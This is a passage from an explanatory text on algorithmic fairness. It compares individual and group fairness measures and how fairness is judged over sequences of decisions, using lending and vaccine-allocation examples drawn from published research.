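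This limit only caps the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, even when the metric is meant to correct for disadvantage. Take the earlier metric, which adds 50 points to every score in B and counts 150 points as a distance of 1. The equal-rate rule passes under this metric, but so do unequal rates. Even in the closest pairing of A with B, the members of each pair are still 50 points apart after the adjustment. That is a distance of one third, so the acceptance rates may differ by up to one third. A lender could therefore give everyone in A a two-in-three chance and everyone in B a one-in-three chance and still pass, although the metric was designed to help B.

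Where the similarity condition doesn't produce equal rates, Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action", which imposes equal rates and then treats similar people as similarly as possible. The compromise in the table follows this idea by keeping the rates equal, limiting the gap in treatment between people with equal scores to ten points, and then giving as many loans as it can to people at 700.

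### One index for both kinds of unfairness

The table measures the two kinds of unfairness separately. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, combine them in one number. They take indices that economists use for income inequality and apply them to the benefits people receive from decisions. For n people with benefits b₁ to bₙ and an average benefit of μ, the index in their experiments is

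E = (1/2n) · Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1].

The index E is zero when everyone benefits equally. For any division of the population into groups, E is the exact sum of two parts. The between-group part is the value E would have if everyone received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

If a loan counts as a benefit of 1 and a refusal as 0, any rule that gives four loans to eight people has an inequality score of 0.5. Under the cutoff rule, 0.125 of this is inequality between the groups and 0.375 is inequality within them. Under the equal-rate rule, all 0.5 is within the groups. Since the number of loans is fixed, equalising the rates has only moved the inequality inside the groups. The rule that accepted A's women and B's men also produces no inequality between A and B or between the sexes, but all 0.5 is between the four combinations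 of group and sex. Speicher and colleagues prove that dividing groups more finely never lowers the between-group part.

Speicher and colleagues also prove that minimising only the inequality between groups can leave more inequality overall. Suppose one developer minimises the whole index and another minimises only the between-group part, both subject to the same accuracy requirement. If their rules differ in between-group inequality, the second developer's rule has more inequality within groups and more overall. They found that existing methods removed unfairness between groups on income data and the COMPAS data. But this was sometimes a small part of the total, and overall unfairness could be worse than with ordinary training.

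Anyone using the index must still choose what counts as a benefit. To measure individual fairness, Speicher and colleagues use a scale based on what people deserve, with 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved loan and 0 for a wrongful refusal. Suppose again that everyone at 700 would repay and nobody at 600 would. The cutoff rule then scores a perfect zero. The equal-rate rule scores 0.125, and a quarter of this is inequality between the groups, because B does better than it deserves and A does worse. On the first scale, the cutoff rule was the one that treated the groups unequally.

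The index also weights groups by size. In one of Speicher and colleagues' examples, 70% of the relevant people belong to one group and 30% to another. If the false positive rates are 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, the between-group part is 0.06. If the rates swap, it falls to 0.04. So in this example the index gives a lower unfairness score when the minority bears the higher error rate, and many people would dispute that this is less unfair.

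### Whether the two readings really conflict

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Reuben Binns accepts that the measures can conflict but denies that the principles behind them do. He starts from the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. Anyone applying it must decide which similarities count, which requires a further view about which differences between people are just. On one such view, luck egalitarianism, people can justly end up worse off through their own choices but not through bad luck. Binns argues that a view of this kind can justify either a group measure or an individual one.

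In his lending example, a bank's records show that men have repaid more often than women. The bank might find that clerks were more lenient with men who missed deadlines, and that women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it considers these causes unjust, it can require equal acceptance rates or adjust women's records before measuring how similar applicants are. Either way, a man may complain that he lost a loan to a "less qualified" woman. If the bank instead concludes that the difference comes from personal choices, it can compare unadjusted records or require equal calibration, meaning that predicted repayment rates match actual ones equally well in both groups.

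| Assumed cause of the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity on unadjusted records | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity on adjusted records | Demographic parity |

Binns argues that the real disagreement is between the two rows. Demographic parity conflicts with judging similarity on unadjusted records because the two rest on opposite assumptions about the cause of the disparity. Pairing an individual measure on adjusted records with equal calibration produces the reverse conflict.

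Binns argues that individual fairness still generalises about groups, only finer ones, each consisting of the people at one point in the metric. A model that satisfies the similarity condition judges an applicant by how earlier people with the same features behaved, and it gives everyone with those features the same result. Legal philosophers have a stricter ideal, individualised justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own facts. Binns suggests that anyone who holds that ideal should reconsider using machine learning for the decision at all.

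The argument works best when a disparity is either wholly just or wholly unjust. If only part of it is unjust, the lender has to estimate how much. The two kinds of measure differ even when everyone agrees on the cause. Suppose everyone accepts that without discrimination B would have had three applicants at 700, as A does. The lender can apply demographic parity on the basis of that belief alone, but can't apply it through a similarity metric until someone decides which two of B's three applicants at 600 belong at 700.

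Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, also consider the two readings complementary. They describe group fairness as dealing with attributes that should be irrelevant to a decision, and individual fairness as dealing with relevant ones. Their example has six loan applicants, three with a protected attribute and three without. Two applicants in each group also have an attribute that is essential for getting a loan. A lender can satisfy both norms by accepting those four people. This works only because the essential attribute is equally common in both groups, whereas among the small lender's applicants, a score of 700 is three times as common in A as in B.

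Jacobs and Wallach hold that the conflict is real and concerns values. They call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people understand the idea itself in different and sometimes incompatible ways. In their view, group fairness leaves out harms that individuals experience, so the dispute is about how much individual experiences should matter. They object to treating it as a debate about formulas because that hides the choice from the people it is most likely to affect. They also find disputes about values within each family of measures, since people disagree about what makes two applicants similar and about which errors to equalise.

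Binns agrees that values are at stake, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. It is about whether a person in A who has a score of 700 and is refused a loan under the equal-rate rule, while someone in B with a 600 gets one, can call the decision unfair. More data on repayment would not resolve it. Suppose discrimination explains the difference in scores between the groups. Binns holds that the refused applicant can't call the decision unfair without disputing that explanation. On Jacobs and Wallach's account, the applicant can accept the explanation and still have a complaint, because one person is bearing the burden of a correction between groups.

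### Methods that pursue both aims

Developers have built systems that try to satisfy both readings to some degree. Benítez-Peña and colleagues searched several databases for papers that address individual and group fairness together. Many mentioned both only in the introduction. The researchers kept those that formally combined or compared the two, and their tables list sixteen works, including Dwork and colleagues' original paper.

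The most common approach adds penalties to the quantity that a model minimises during training:

total loss = prediction error + λ_G · (disparity between groups) + λ_I · (inconsistency between similar people).

The weights λ_G and λ_I determine how much accuracy the developer will give up for each kind of fairness. The developer can trace the Pareto frontier, the set of models on which no aim can improve without another getting worse, by training a model at many weights. Away from the frontier, both kinds of fairness can improve together. For example, in an odd month the alternating rule gives loans to everyone in A, three of whom have scores of 700. If the lender switched to the equal-rate rule, it would still make three loans to people with scores of 700, but the gap in loan rates between the groups would fall from 100 percentage points to zero, and the gap between people with equal scores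 would fall from 100 percentage points to 33.

Other methods work before or after training. A 2013 method replaces individuals with a small number of representative profiles, chosen so that a person's profile reveals little about their group. A 2019 method changes only uncertain decisions near the cutoff, where a small correction can reduce both group and individual unfairness.

The evidence for these methods is thin. The income, German credit and COMPAS datasets each appear in at least half of the sixteen works, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues found few tests on images or language. Only 56% of the works have public code. Some methods take hours to run or require a developer to train several models, but only one work systematically examines the trade-off between computation and both fairness and accuracy. Most methods also assume that the developer knows every person's protected attributes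 during training, which is rarely true in practice.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite theoretical work that finds the two kinds of fairness incompatible except in trivial cases. They also describe a dissenting 2022 proposal, "accurate fairness", which ties each person's treatment to their true outcome and suggests that some apparent trade-offs come from biased data. A lender that accepts the trade-off still has to set the two weights. The review found little guidance on how to choose them or match them to legal and social requirements.

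## Choosing when a sequence of decisions is judged

A lender that has decided which applicants to compare still has to decide when to compare them. Suppose for now that its decisions don't change the applicants, so only the record of decisions grows.

The two vaccine plans of Alamdari and colleagues show why the timing of the judgement matters. Both end with 40,000 doses for each country, but the A-first plan supplies country A before country B, while the even plan supplies both equally every month. Real programmes such as COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid vaccines, face this choice too. COVAX aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm used past allocations as an input.

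### Status, filter and aggregation

Alamdari and colleagues build norms about time from three functions, which together they call a fairness scheme:

- The status function, U, gives each party a number for how well it has done so far. For the vaccine plans, this can be the number of doses received.
- The filter, B, selects the moments at which to judge fairness.
- The extended aggregation function, W_ex, combines the statuses at those moments into one score. A higher score means a fairer record.

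If the filter selects the moments t₁ to t_k, and U(t) stands for the parties' statuses at moment t, the score of a record is

W_ex(U(t₁), U(t₂), …, U(t_k)).

A decision rule that involves chance can produce many different records, so its score is the expected score of the records it produces.

A simple method is to score each moment separately and then combine the scores. Here, a month's score is the negative of the gap, in thousands, between the two countries' total doses so far.

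| After month | A-first plan: doses for A and B | Score | Even plan: doses for A and B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 and 0 | −20 | 10 and 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 and 0 | −40 | 20 and 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 and 20 | −20 | 30 and 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 and 40 | 0 | 40 and 40 | 0 |

Under end-of-sequence fairness, the filter selects only the last month, and both plans score 0. Under periodic fairness, it selects every p-th month, so with p = 2 the A-first plan scores −40 and then 0. Under anytime fairness, it selects every month, and the A-first plan loses points in three months out of four. Bounded fairness is the most general version, because the choice of moments can depend on what has happened. For example, an auditor might judge after every million doses instead of every month, so a delayed shipment would postpone the judgment.

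The auditor must also choose how to combine the scores. For the A-first plan, the monthly scores add up to −80, their average is −20 and the worst is −40. Totals are comparable only between records of equal length, because a longer record has more chances to lose points. If only the worst score counts, later improvement cannot raise the result.

### The alternating rule on different calendars

The small lender's alternating rule serves group A in odd months and group B in even ones. After an odd number n of months, A has been served in (n + 1)/2 of them and B in (n − 1)/2, so the gap between their cumulative acceptance rates is 1/n. After an even number of months the gap is zero. A verdict reached during the rule's first year therefore depends on the month in which the rule is judged.

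| When the auditor checks | Gaps found | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every two months | 0 six times | 0 | 0 |
| Every three months | 1/3, 0, 1/9, 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Every month | 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5, 0, 1/7, 0, 1/9, 0, 1/11, 0 | 0.16 | 1 |

More frequent checks can be less strict. Six checks at two-month intervals find nothing, while four quarterly checks find two gaps. A lender that could choose its own filter might propose a check each time group B has just received loans. This rule selects only even months, when the gap is zero, although it sounds like a safeguard for B.

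Suppose the norm tolerates a gap of up to 0.1. The rule breaches it in months 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 but not after that, because the gap is 1/9 (about 0.11) in month 9 and 1/11 (about 0.09) in month 11. If the norm applies from the start, the rule fails after one month, whereas it passes with a burn-in of nine months. The lender still refuses a whole group every month from month 10 onwards, so it treats no one better than before, but each refusal is now a smaller part of the record.

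### Adding up by moment or by party

If each moment is scored first, a gap of 20,000 doses gets the same score whichever country is behind, so injustices in opposite directions add up instead of offsetting each other. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also consider totalling each party's treatment over time before combining the parties. At each moment, they subtract the average status from the party's own status. The result is negative if the record so far is unfair to that party and positive if it is unfair in the party's favour. They then add up each party's results over time, and one possible score is the negative of the sum of the squared totals.

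A third vaccine plan illustrates the difference. It sends 20,000 doses a month to A, B, B and A in that order. A is 20,000 doses ahead after the first month and 20,000 behind after the third, and the countries are level after the second and fourth. Relative to the average, A's results are +10,000, 0, −10,000 and 0, which add up to zero, as do B's. Under the A-first plan, A's results add up to +40,000 and B's to −40,000.

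| Order of deliveries | Scoring each month first | Totalling each country first |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries every month | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, B, A | −40 | 0 |
| A, A, B, B | −80 | −3,200 |

The two columns use different scales, so only the ranking within each column matters. The sequence A, B, B, A is as fair as sending equal shipments every month if the auditor totals by country, but not if the auditor scores each month first.

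The result for the alternating rule also depends on the status function. If the status is each group's acceptance rate in the current month alone, the difference between A and B is +1 in odd months and −1 in even months. Scoring by month then gives twelve injustices of the largest possible size in a year, while totalling by group gives none. If the status is instead the cumulative acceptance rate, totalling by group does give an injustice, because B catches up with A after every even month but never moves ahead, so A's advantages in odd months are never offset. Over a year, A's total is about +0.94 and B's about −0.94.

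Letting later gains cancel earlier losses suits benefits that are worth the same whenever they arrive. It suits vaccine doses less well, since a later dose can't undo an illness that an earlier one could have prevented. A developer who picks an order of aggregation therefore takes a moral position on whether a later favour makes up for an earlier harm.

### Fair every month and fair overall

Cimpean and colleagues point out that fairness over a long stretch of decisions doesn't guarantee fairness over any part of it, nor does fairness over a short stretch guarantee fairness over a longer one. The alternating rule illustrates the first point. The second is less obvious, but it can happen when the number of applicants varies. Suppose six people from A and two from B apply in one month, and the lender accepts half of each group. The next month, two people from A and six from B apply, but the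 lender has run out of money and refuses everyone. The groups' acceptance rates are equal in each month, but over both months A's rate is three out of eight and B's is one out of eight.

Small differences can also build up. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob share a cake and a doughnut. Both value the doughnut at 0.5, but Alice values the cake at 0.2 and Bob values it at 0.3. A rule that maximizes the worse-off person's value gives Alice the doughnut and Bob the cake, because the worse-off person then gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. If the rule makes this choice ten times, ignoring the past each time, Alice ends up with 5 and Bob with 3.

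The theory of fair division studies how to share goods among people who value them differently, including whether a planner can be fair on several timescales at once. In *Temporal Fair Division*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024) consider goods that arrive over several days. They distinguish fairness on each day alone, fairness of everything allocated up to each day, and fairness at the end. Exact equality is impossible when two people want a single indivisible good, so the paper uses standards that allow for a difference of one good. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own once a single good is removed from that other share. A weaker standard, proportionality up to one good, requires each of n people's shares, plus at most one more good, to be worth at least 1/n of the total to that person.

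For two people, Cookson and colleagues show that a planner can always achieve envy-freeness up to one good, both within each day's goods and across all goods given out so far. For three or more, earlier work by He and co-authors found that maintaining this standard after every arrival can be impossible. The planner in these models knows in advance what will arrive and how much everyone values it, but the standard can still fail because the planner can't take back what it has already given out.

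Chen (2026), in a separate work also titled *Temporal Fair Division*, proves that proportionality up to one item is always possible after every arrival, both for goods and for chores (items nobody wants), and gives an efficient method for achieving it. With three people, the method for goods also limits envy: each person values their own share at least half as much as anyone else's share with one good removed. But with three or more people, some sequences of chores force the planner to exceed any fixed bound on envy. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling* (2026) asks whether negative results of this kind are inherent in the problem or follow from the assumption that planners must hand out goods as soon as they arrive.

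The small lender's task is easier if it cares only about the number of loans per group. With two groups and every loan counted equally, it can keep the groups within one loan of each other by always giving the next loan to the group with fewer. It then has to choose the group before looking at anyone's score.

### What the system has to store

In month 7 the lender faces the same situation as in month 6, with the same eight scores and money for four loans, but the alternating rule requires it to serve the other group. Alamdari and colleagues call this kind of fairness non-Markovian, meaning that assessing it requires the history as well as the present situation. The equal-rate rule doesn't need the history, because it gives loans to half of each group every month and so never has an imbalance to correct. A lender that wants to correct past imbalances has to store some information about them.

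Sometimes a system needs to store very little. The alternating rule needs a single bit to show whose turn it is. A system that judges fairness every p months needs a counter that restarts after p months to show when the next judgment is due. Total loans per group are harder to store because they grow without limit.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that a system with a finite memory can always work out the parties' current status if and only if the status function has a finite number of possible values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the records that produce it. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a record once, in order. When these conditions hold, the system can run one automaton for each value side by side, and exactly one of them will accept the record at any moment. The conditions are also necessary, because any finite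 memory that always gives the right status can itself serve as such an automaton.

A status with only a few possible values can still require unlimited memory. Suppose the status shows only which group has had more good months (A, B or neither). To keep it correct, the machine has to store how many months the leading group is ahead, so that it can detect when the other group catches up. The lead can be any whole number, so any fixed number of internal states will eventually be too small.

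The theorem concerns records of any length. Alamdari and colleagues note that a system may not run long enough to reach such limits. In that case, it can just store the totals. They also show that once the memory provides the status, standard learning methods can find the best rule, as long as the fairness score is a sum over moments.

### Learning to share doughnuts and loans

A large memory can make learning slow. Alamdari and colleagues simulated a shop that bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps for five customers. Up to 100 doughnuts can be distributed among five people in about 97 million ways, and a program that learns by trial and error will encounter few of them. Their algorithm, FairQCM, learns more from each trial. After a real step, it calculates what the reward would have been if the same step had followed a different history. This requires no further trials because the developer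 has already specified how to update the memory and score fairness.

In the simulation, each customer is at the counter 80% of the time. The server chooses who gets the doughnut, and it is wasted if that customer is absent. The fairness score at each step is the sum of log(1 + doughnuts received so far) over all customers. A customer's first doughnut raises this sum by 0.69 and their tenth by 0.10, so the program does best by serving those who have had the fewest.

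Alamdari and colleagues compared FairQCM with programs that learned only from real steps. One stored each customer's doughnut total, and another stored how many more doughnuts each customer had than the customer with the fewest. A third reset all totals to zero whenever they were equal. A fourth used a recurrent neural network, which learns its own summary of the past. FairQCM scored highest on fairness among the learning programs. The recurrent network did better than some of the others and learned more quickly not to waste doughnuts.

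The lending simulation has two applicants in each group. At the start, applicants in group A have a 50% chance of repaying and those in group B have a 90% chance. At each of 40 steps, the lender gives one applicant a loan. The lender needs a profit margin of 10%, and the fairness score is the negative of the difference between the groups' total loans so far. FairQCM again had the best fairness scores, and every program reached the required profit.

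Both simulations are very small. They measure fairness at every step, so they compare ways of learning from the record but don't show how end-of-sequence fairness differs from periodic or anytime fairness. In the lending simulation, a default lowers the borrower's credit score, but the fairness measure counts only loans, so a group could receive its full share of loans and still end up with worse credit.

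### Letting the past fade

Kumar and Yeoh propose a memory that gives old decisions less weight. After each step, a party's stored total is

Z(t) = γ · Z(t − 1) + u(t),

where u(t) is the benefit the party has just received and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the current step counts, and if γ is 1, the whole past counts equally. With γ = 0.9, a benefit loses half its weight after about 6.6 steps, and with γ = 0.99 after about 69. If no step can bring a benefit of more than 1, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. The range of values to store therefore no longer depends on how long the system runs. Storing plain averages doesn't achieve this, because the system also needs to know how many steps each average covers.

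Past-discounting gives the most recent treatment the most weight each time the system assesses fairness. The usual discount in reinforcement learning instead reduces the weight of future rewards. In Alamdari and colleagues' lending simulation, that discount gives fairness at step 40 only about 14% of the weight of fairness at step 1.

Kumar and Yeoh tested their memory mechanism on ten parties competing for two items at each step. A party that receives an item gains a benefit equal to its current need, a random number between 0 and 1. Two advantaged parties always have needs between 0.8 and 1, so a program that maximises total benefit would keep choosing them. They trained a standard learning algorithm for a million steps on runs of 100 to 10,000 steps, repeating each set-up ten times. The reward depended mainly on improving either the worst-off party's position or the product of all parties'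 benefits. Kumar and Yeoh measured the final inequality on full, undiscounted totals, whatever memory the program used.

Programs without memory produced high inequality throughout. Programs with full memory did well on runs of up to 500 steps, but on runs of 10,000 steps they were no fairer than programs without memory. Programs with discounted memory learned fair rules even on the longest runs. A discount factor (γ) of 0.9 was enough when the reward used the product of benefits, but helping the worst-off party required a γ of 0.99.

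A full memory may still be usable despite these results. Training lasted a million steps, or only 100 runs of 10,000 steps, and Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge that some of the weaker programs seemed to be catching up near the end. But the discounted programs learned from the same number of runs, so the discount helped. Since the final test used undiscounted totals, the experiment supports discounting as a way to learn a fair rule, but not as a definition of fairness.

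If discounting is part of the norm, whether a rule passes can depend on γ. Suppose an auditor uses discounted averages to compare the groups' acceptance rates under the alternating rule. With γ = 0.9, the gap settles at about 0.05, which is within a tolerance of 0.1. With γ = 0.8, it settles at about 0.11, so the rule fails however long it runs. Cimpean and colleagues use a sliding window of recent decisions as another way to limit the history. Under the alternating rule, the gap is always zero over a two-month window and one third over a three-month window.

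With a shorter memory, past unfairness also affects the measured gap for less time. Suppose the lender gives every loan to A for a year and then switches permanently to the equal-rate rule, without compensating B. The table shows when the gap in acceptance rates first falls to 0.1 or less.

| What the auditor counts | First month within tolerance |
|---|---|
| The whole record, equally weighted | 120 |
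| The whole record, discounted with γ = 0.99 | 83 |
| The whole record, discounted with γ = 0.9 | 32 |
| The last 12 months only | 23 |

After nine years of equal treatment, the lender satisfies even a norm about the undiscounted average, because the bad year becomes a smaller part of the record. A norm about total loans is stricter, because A stays 48 loans ahead until the lender gives B more loans than A. Closing that gap takes a full year of lending only to B. With discounted totals and γ = 0.9, five months of lending only to B would almost close it.

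Kumar and Yeoh defend discounting with psychological research showing that people forgive wrongs more readily as time passes. This research describes how people judge, but someone in group B could still reasonably object to a lender that programs the forgiveness in advance. Kumar and Yeoh also say that full memory is especially relevant to long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting historical disparities is crucial.

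They also give an example in favour of forgetting. Alice is the only participant for ten steps and receives everything, and then Bob joins. A system with a full memory would favour Bob until he had caught up, although Alice took nothing from him. Discounting shortens this period, but it would shorten Bob's compensation just as much if he had been there from the start and the system had wrongly refused him. A status function that starts counting when Bob arrives would avoid penalising Alice and still fully record any later wrong done to him.

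## Fairness to the same person across many decisions

A lender that learns from its loans will change its view of who is likely to repay, so it may accept an applicant this year who is similar to someone it refused last year. The similarity condition doesn't settle whether this is unfair, because it only limits how differently one rule may treat similar people at one time.

### Last year's applicant and this year's

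In *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, Gupta and Kamble (2018) extend the similarity condition over time in two ways. They assume that applicants agree on which decisions are better. For example, everyone prefers a larger loan to a smaller one. Let x(t) be the decision at time t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let d be the distance between the people who apply at times t and t′. The constant K sets the scale, as L does in that condition.

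- Fairness-across-time requires |x(t) − x(t′)| ≤ K · d for every pair of times.
- Fairness-in-hindsight requires x(t) ≥ x(t′) − K · d whenever t′ is earlier than t.

Under fairness-across-time, two identical applicants must get the same loan even if they apply ten years apart. Under fairness-in-hindsight, the later applicant must get at least as much as the earlier one and may get more. The earlier applicant has no complaint, because the norm compares her only with people who applied before her. Gupta and Kamble also let K grow with the time between two decisions, so older decisions constrain new ones less. This doesn't loosen the constraint for identical applicants, because the distance between them is zero whatever K is.

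They defend the one-sided condition by comparing it with legal precedent, which binds only later cases. The comparison is loose, since precedent can also prevent a court from being more lenient. Their evidence on prices fits the condition better, because customers judge a price by what they paid before and resent increases that higher costs don't explain.

A lender that already knows who will repay loses nothing in the long run under either condition, because it can find the best rule that satisfies the similarity condition and use it for everyone. When the lender has to learn who will repay, its losses differ sharply between the two conditions. Gupta and Kamble measure these losses by regret, the gap between what the lender earns and what that best rule would have earned.

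Under fairness-across-time, regret grows in proportion to the number of applicants in all but trivial cases. Suppose a bank enters a new market where it observes only an applicant's age, and doesn't know whether younger or older people default more. It must lend every later 18-year-old the same amount it lent the first, even if that amount was a mistake.

Fairness-in-hindsight allows the bank to start with small loans. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration, gives everyone the same small loan until the repayments strongly favour one explanation of who defaults. It then switches to the best rule that satisfies the similarity condition and still gives everyone at least that small loan. Nobody is treated worse than a similar earlier applicant, and the average regret per applicant falls towards zero.

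The size of the first loans is hard to choose. The bank may learn little from tiny loans because almost everybody may repay them, but if the first loans are large, it must keep making large loans to people it now expects to default. Suppose that as loans get smaller, the information in each repayment shrinks with the square of the loan size. With a million applicants expected, the algorithm then starts at 1% of the maximum loan, and its regret grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of applicants. Gupta and Kamble prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

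This learning puts early applicants at a disadvantage. A reliable borrower who applies in the first month gets the token loan, an identical borrower a year later gets the full amount, and the norm counts both decisions as fair. The norm also makes it hard for the lender to become less generous, because one large loan raises the minimum for all similar applicants who come later, even if the economy worsens.

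The small lender would gain nothing from the looser condition. If it gives equal scores equal chances, its four loans a month make the chances at 700 and at 600 add up to one, so one can rise only if the other falls, which the condition forbids. The lender could improve anyone's chances later only by lending less at first. Its alternating rule breaks both conditions, because a member of A at 700 is certain to get a loan in January and certain to be refused in February.

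Gupta and Kamble describe another option, proposed by Heidari and Krause in 2018, which applies the similarity condition only to people who arrive within a fixed number of periods of one another. A lender would then no longer be bound by old decisions about kinds of applicant it rarely sees. But for the small lender, even a two-month window would prevent the rule from ever changing, because each month's decisions would have to match those of the month before.

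### Learning without favouring the less qualified

Meritocratic fairness forbids giving a less qualified person a better chance than a more qualified one. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) shows that enforcing this norm during learning can slow the search for the best decision rule, even when that rule satisfies the norm. The norm looks easier to satisfy during learning than it is, because a decision-maker such as a lender already wants to find the best borrowers.

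In the simplest model, a loan officer has sorted applicants into k classes. In each round the officer lends to someone from one class and sees only whether that person repays. The norm requires that, with high probability, no class ever has a better chance of getting a loan than another class whose average repayment is at least as high. The officer doesn't know these averages and has to estimate each one with a confidence interval.

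While the intervals for two classes overlap, either class could be the better one, so the officer must give both the same chance. The same rule applies to classes linked by a chain of overlaps. Suppose the intervals for three classes run from 50% to 70%, from 65% to 85% and from 80% to 95%. The officer can be confident that the third class repays more often than the first, but all three must still have equal chances because the first overlaps with the second and the second with the third. Once a gap opens in the chain, the officer can permanently drop the classes below it.

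Without the norm, a learner needs a number of rounds proportional to k, the number of classes, to do usefully better than guessing. The norm raises this to a number proportional to k³, and Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair method can improve on it. The proof uses classes whose averages differ by about 1/k. Distinguishing two such classes takes about k² observations of each, and a learner that gives all k classes equal chances needs about k³ rounds to collect them.

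The number of rounds needed depends on how applicants' features predict repayment. If the probability of repaying is a weighted sum of the features, the number stays manageable. If people repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default, it can grow exponentially with the number of features. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), a follow-up by the same group, obtains better guarantees with fewer assumptions, including fewer about how many people the system selects at once.

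Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the norm to systems whose decisions change the situation they face next. A firm that recruits from an unfamiliar pool may lose productivity at first but end up with stronger applicants. A norm that ranked options by immediate payoff would forbid such recruiting. Jabbari and colleagues therefore rank options by long-term reward, with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight.

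Learning under this version of the norm can be extremely slow. The proof uses a chain of states with two options in each, one leading to the next state and the other back to the start. All states give the same reward, except that the last may give more, and the learner can't find out without reaching it. If the last state gives no more than the others, both options are equally good everywhere, so the norm requires the learner to choose them with equal probability until it has evidence otherwise. With 20 states, the learner in effect has to toss a coin until it comes up heads 19 times in a row, which takes about a million tosses on average. A learner free to keep choosing the option that leads forward gets there in 19 moves.

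Allowing slightly unequal chances, which Jabbari and colleagues call approximate-choice fairness, helps little. If the two chances may differ by ten percentage points, the learner still needs about 190,000 moves on average, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Ignoring small differences in merit does help. Approximate-action fairness lets the learner favour a worse option, provided it is worse by no more than a set allowance. At the start of a long chain, discounting makes the distant reward almost worthless, so the learner may choose either option there. Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm for this norm that needs a number of steps polynomial, rather than exponential, in the number of states.

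The number is still exponential in 1/(1 − γ), and they prove that this is unavoidable. With two options, the relevant term is about a thousand when γ is 0.9 and more than 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99. The relaxation therefore works for a system that looks a few steps ahead but is impractical for one that gives the distant future nearly full weight.

Jabbari and colleagues apply the norm during learning as well as after it, because a system may spend years learning from decisions about real applicants. They also acknowledge that the norm demands little. It allows a firm to favour group A whenever A's candidates are better and choose at random whenever B's are. It defines merit by the firm's long-term reward, which does not measure how the applicants' lives go. It also does not compare one round with another, so a lender may refuse someone today and accept a less qualified person tomorrow. Jabbari and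 colleagues leave open whether a norm of this kind could constrain decisions across rounds without a large loss of performance.

### Fair decisions that add up to an unfair result

People often apply more than once. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, point out that for a home loan, a job or a college place, what matters most is usually getting at least one acceptance. They call a system OR-fair if people's chances of at least one acceptance satisfy the similarity condition. If an applicant's chance at the i-th attempt is pᵢ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

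1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Under the metric that counts 100 points as a distance of 1, the chances of applicants with scores of 690 and 700 may differ by up to ten percentage points. If their chances are 20% and 30% at every attempt, each decision stays within that limit.

| Applications | Chance of at least one loan at 690 | Chance at 700 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 10 |
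| 2 | 36% | 51% | 15 |
| 4 | 59% | 76% | 17 |
| 8 | 83% | 94% | 11 |
| 10 | 89% | 97% | 8 |

After two applications the combined result already breaks the condition, though an auditor who examined each decision separately would find nothing wrong. The gap later shrinks, because anyone who applies often enough will almost certainly succeed. But few people apply for ten loans, and the violation is largest at about the number of attempts a determined applicant might make.

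The problem arises when chances are low. If the two applicants had chances of 50% and 60%, applying twice would raise their chances of at least one acceptance to 75% and 84%, narrowing the gap from ten points to nine. Dwork and Ilvento prove more generally that if a system is OR-fair and everyone has at least a 50% chance of being accepted at least once, the system stays OR-fair when it adds another fair decision that also gives everyone at least a 50% chance.

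Unequal numbers of attempts create a larger gap, even when each decision treats people the same. Of two people at 700, one who can afford to apply only once has a 30% chance of success, while one who applies four times has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

Group rates that are equal for one decision can also become unequal over several. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of success on each attempt, while half of the other group has a 100% chance and half has 50%, so both groups average 75%. After two attempts, the rate of at least one success is 93.75% in the first group and 87.5% in the second. This gap is a new unfairness when group rates are compared, even though individuals' chances have moved closer together, which is an improvement when individuals are compared.

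Decisions by different organisations can also interfere with each other. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids to show each of them its advertisement 80% of the time. A grocery company, which always outbids the employer, bids 50% of the time for one of them, a new parent, and 10% of the time for the other person. The parent then has a 40% chance of seeing the job advertisement and the other person has a 72% chance, although the employer treated them identically.

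As a remedy, Dwork and Ilvento propose that the advertising platform pick one advertiser at random before looking at the person, and then apply only that advertiser's rule. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, both people see the job advertisement 40% of the time. They are now treated equally, but the parent sees the advertisement no more often than before, and the other person sees it much less often. Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that the method reduces the total number of advertisements shown.

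### Whether a later loan makes up for an earlier refusal

OR fairness treats a loan in December as equivalent to a loan in January. Whether that is right depends partly on which parts of people's lives a fairness norm should compare. The philosophers Dennis McKerlie, in *Equality and Time* (1989), and Larry Temkin, in *Inequality* (1993), asked this question about equality in general. A norm could compare whole lives, the parts of lives that happen at the same time, or corresponding stages of life, such as one person's youth with another's, even if they were born decades apart.

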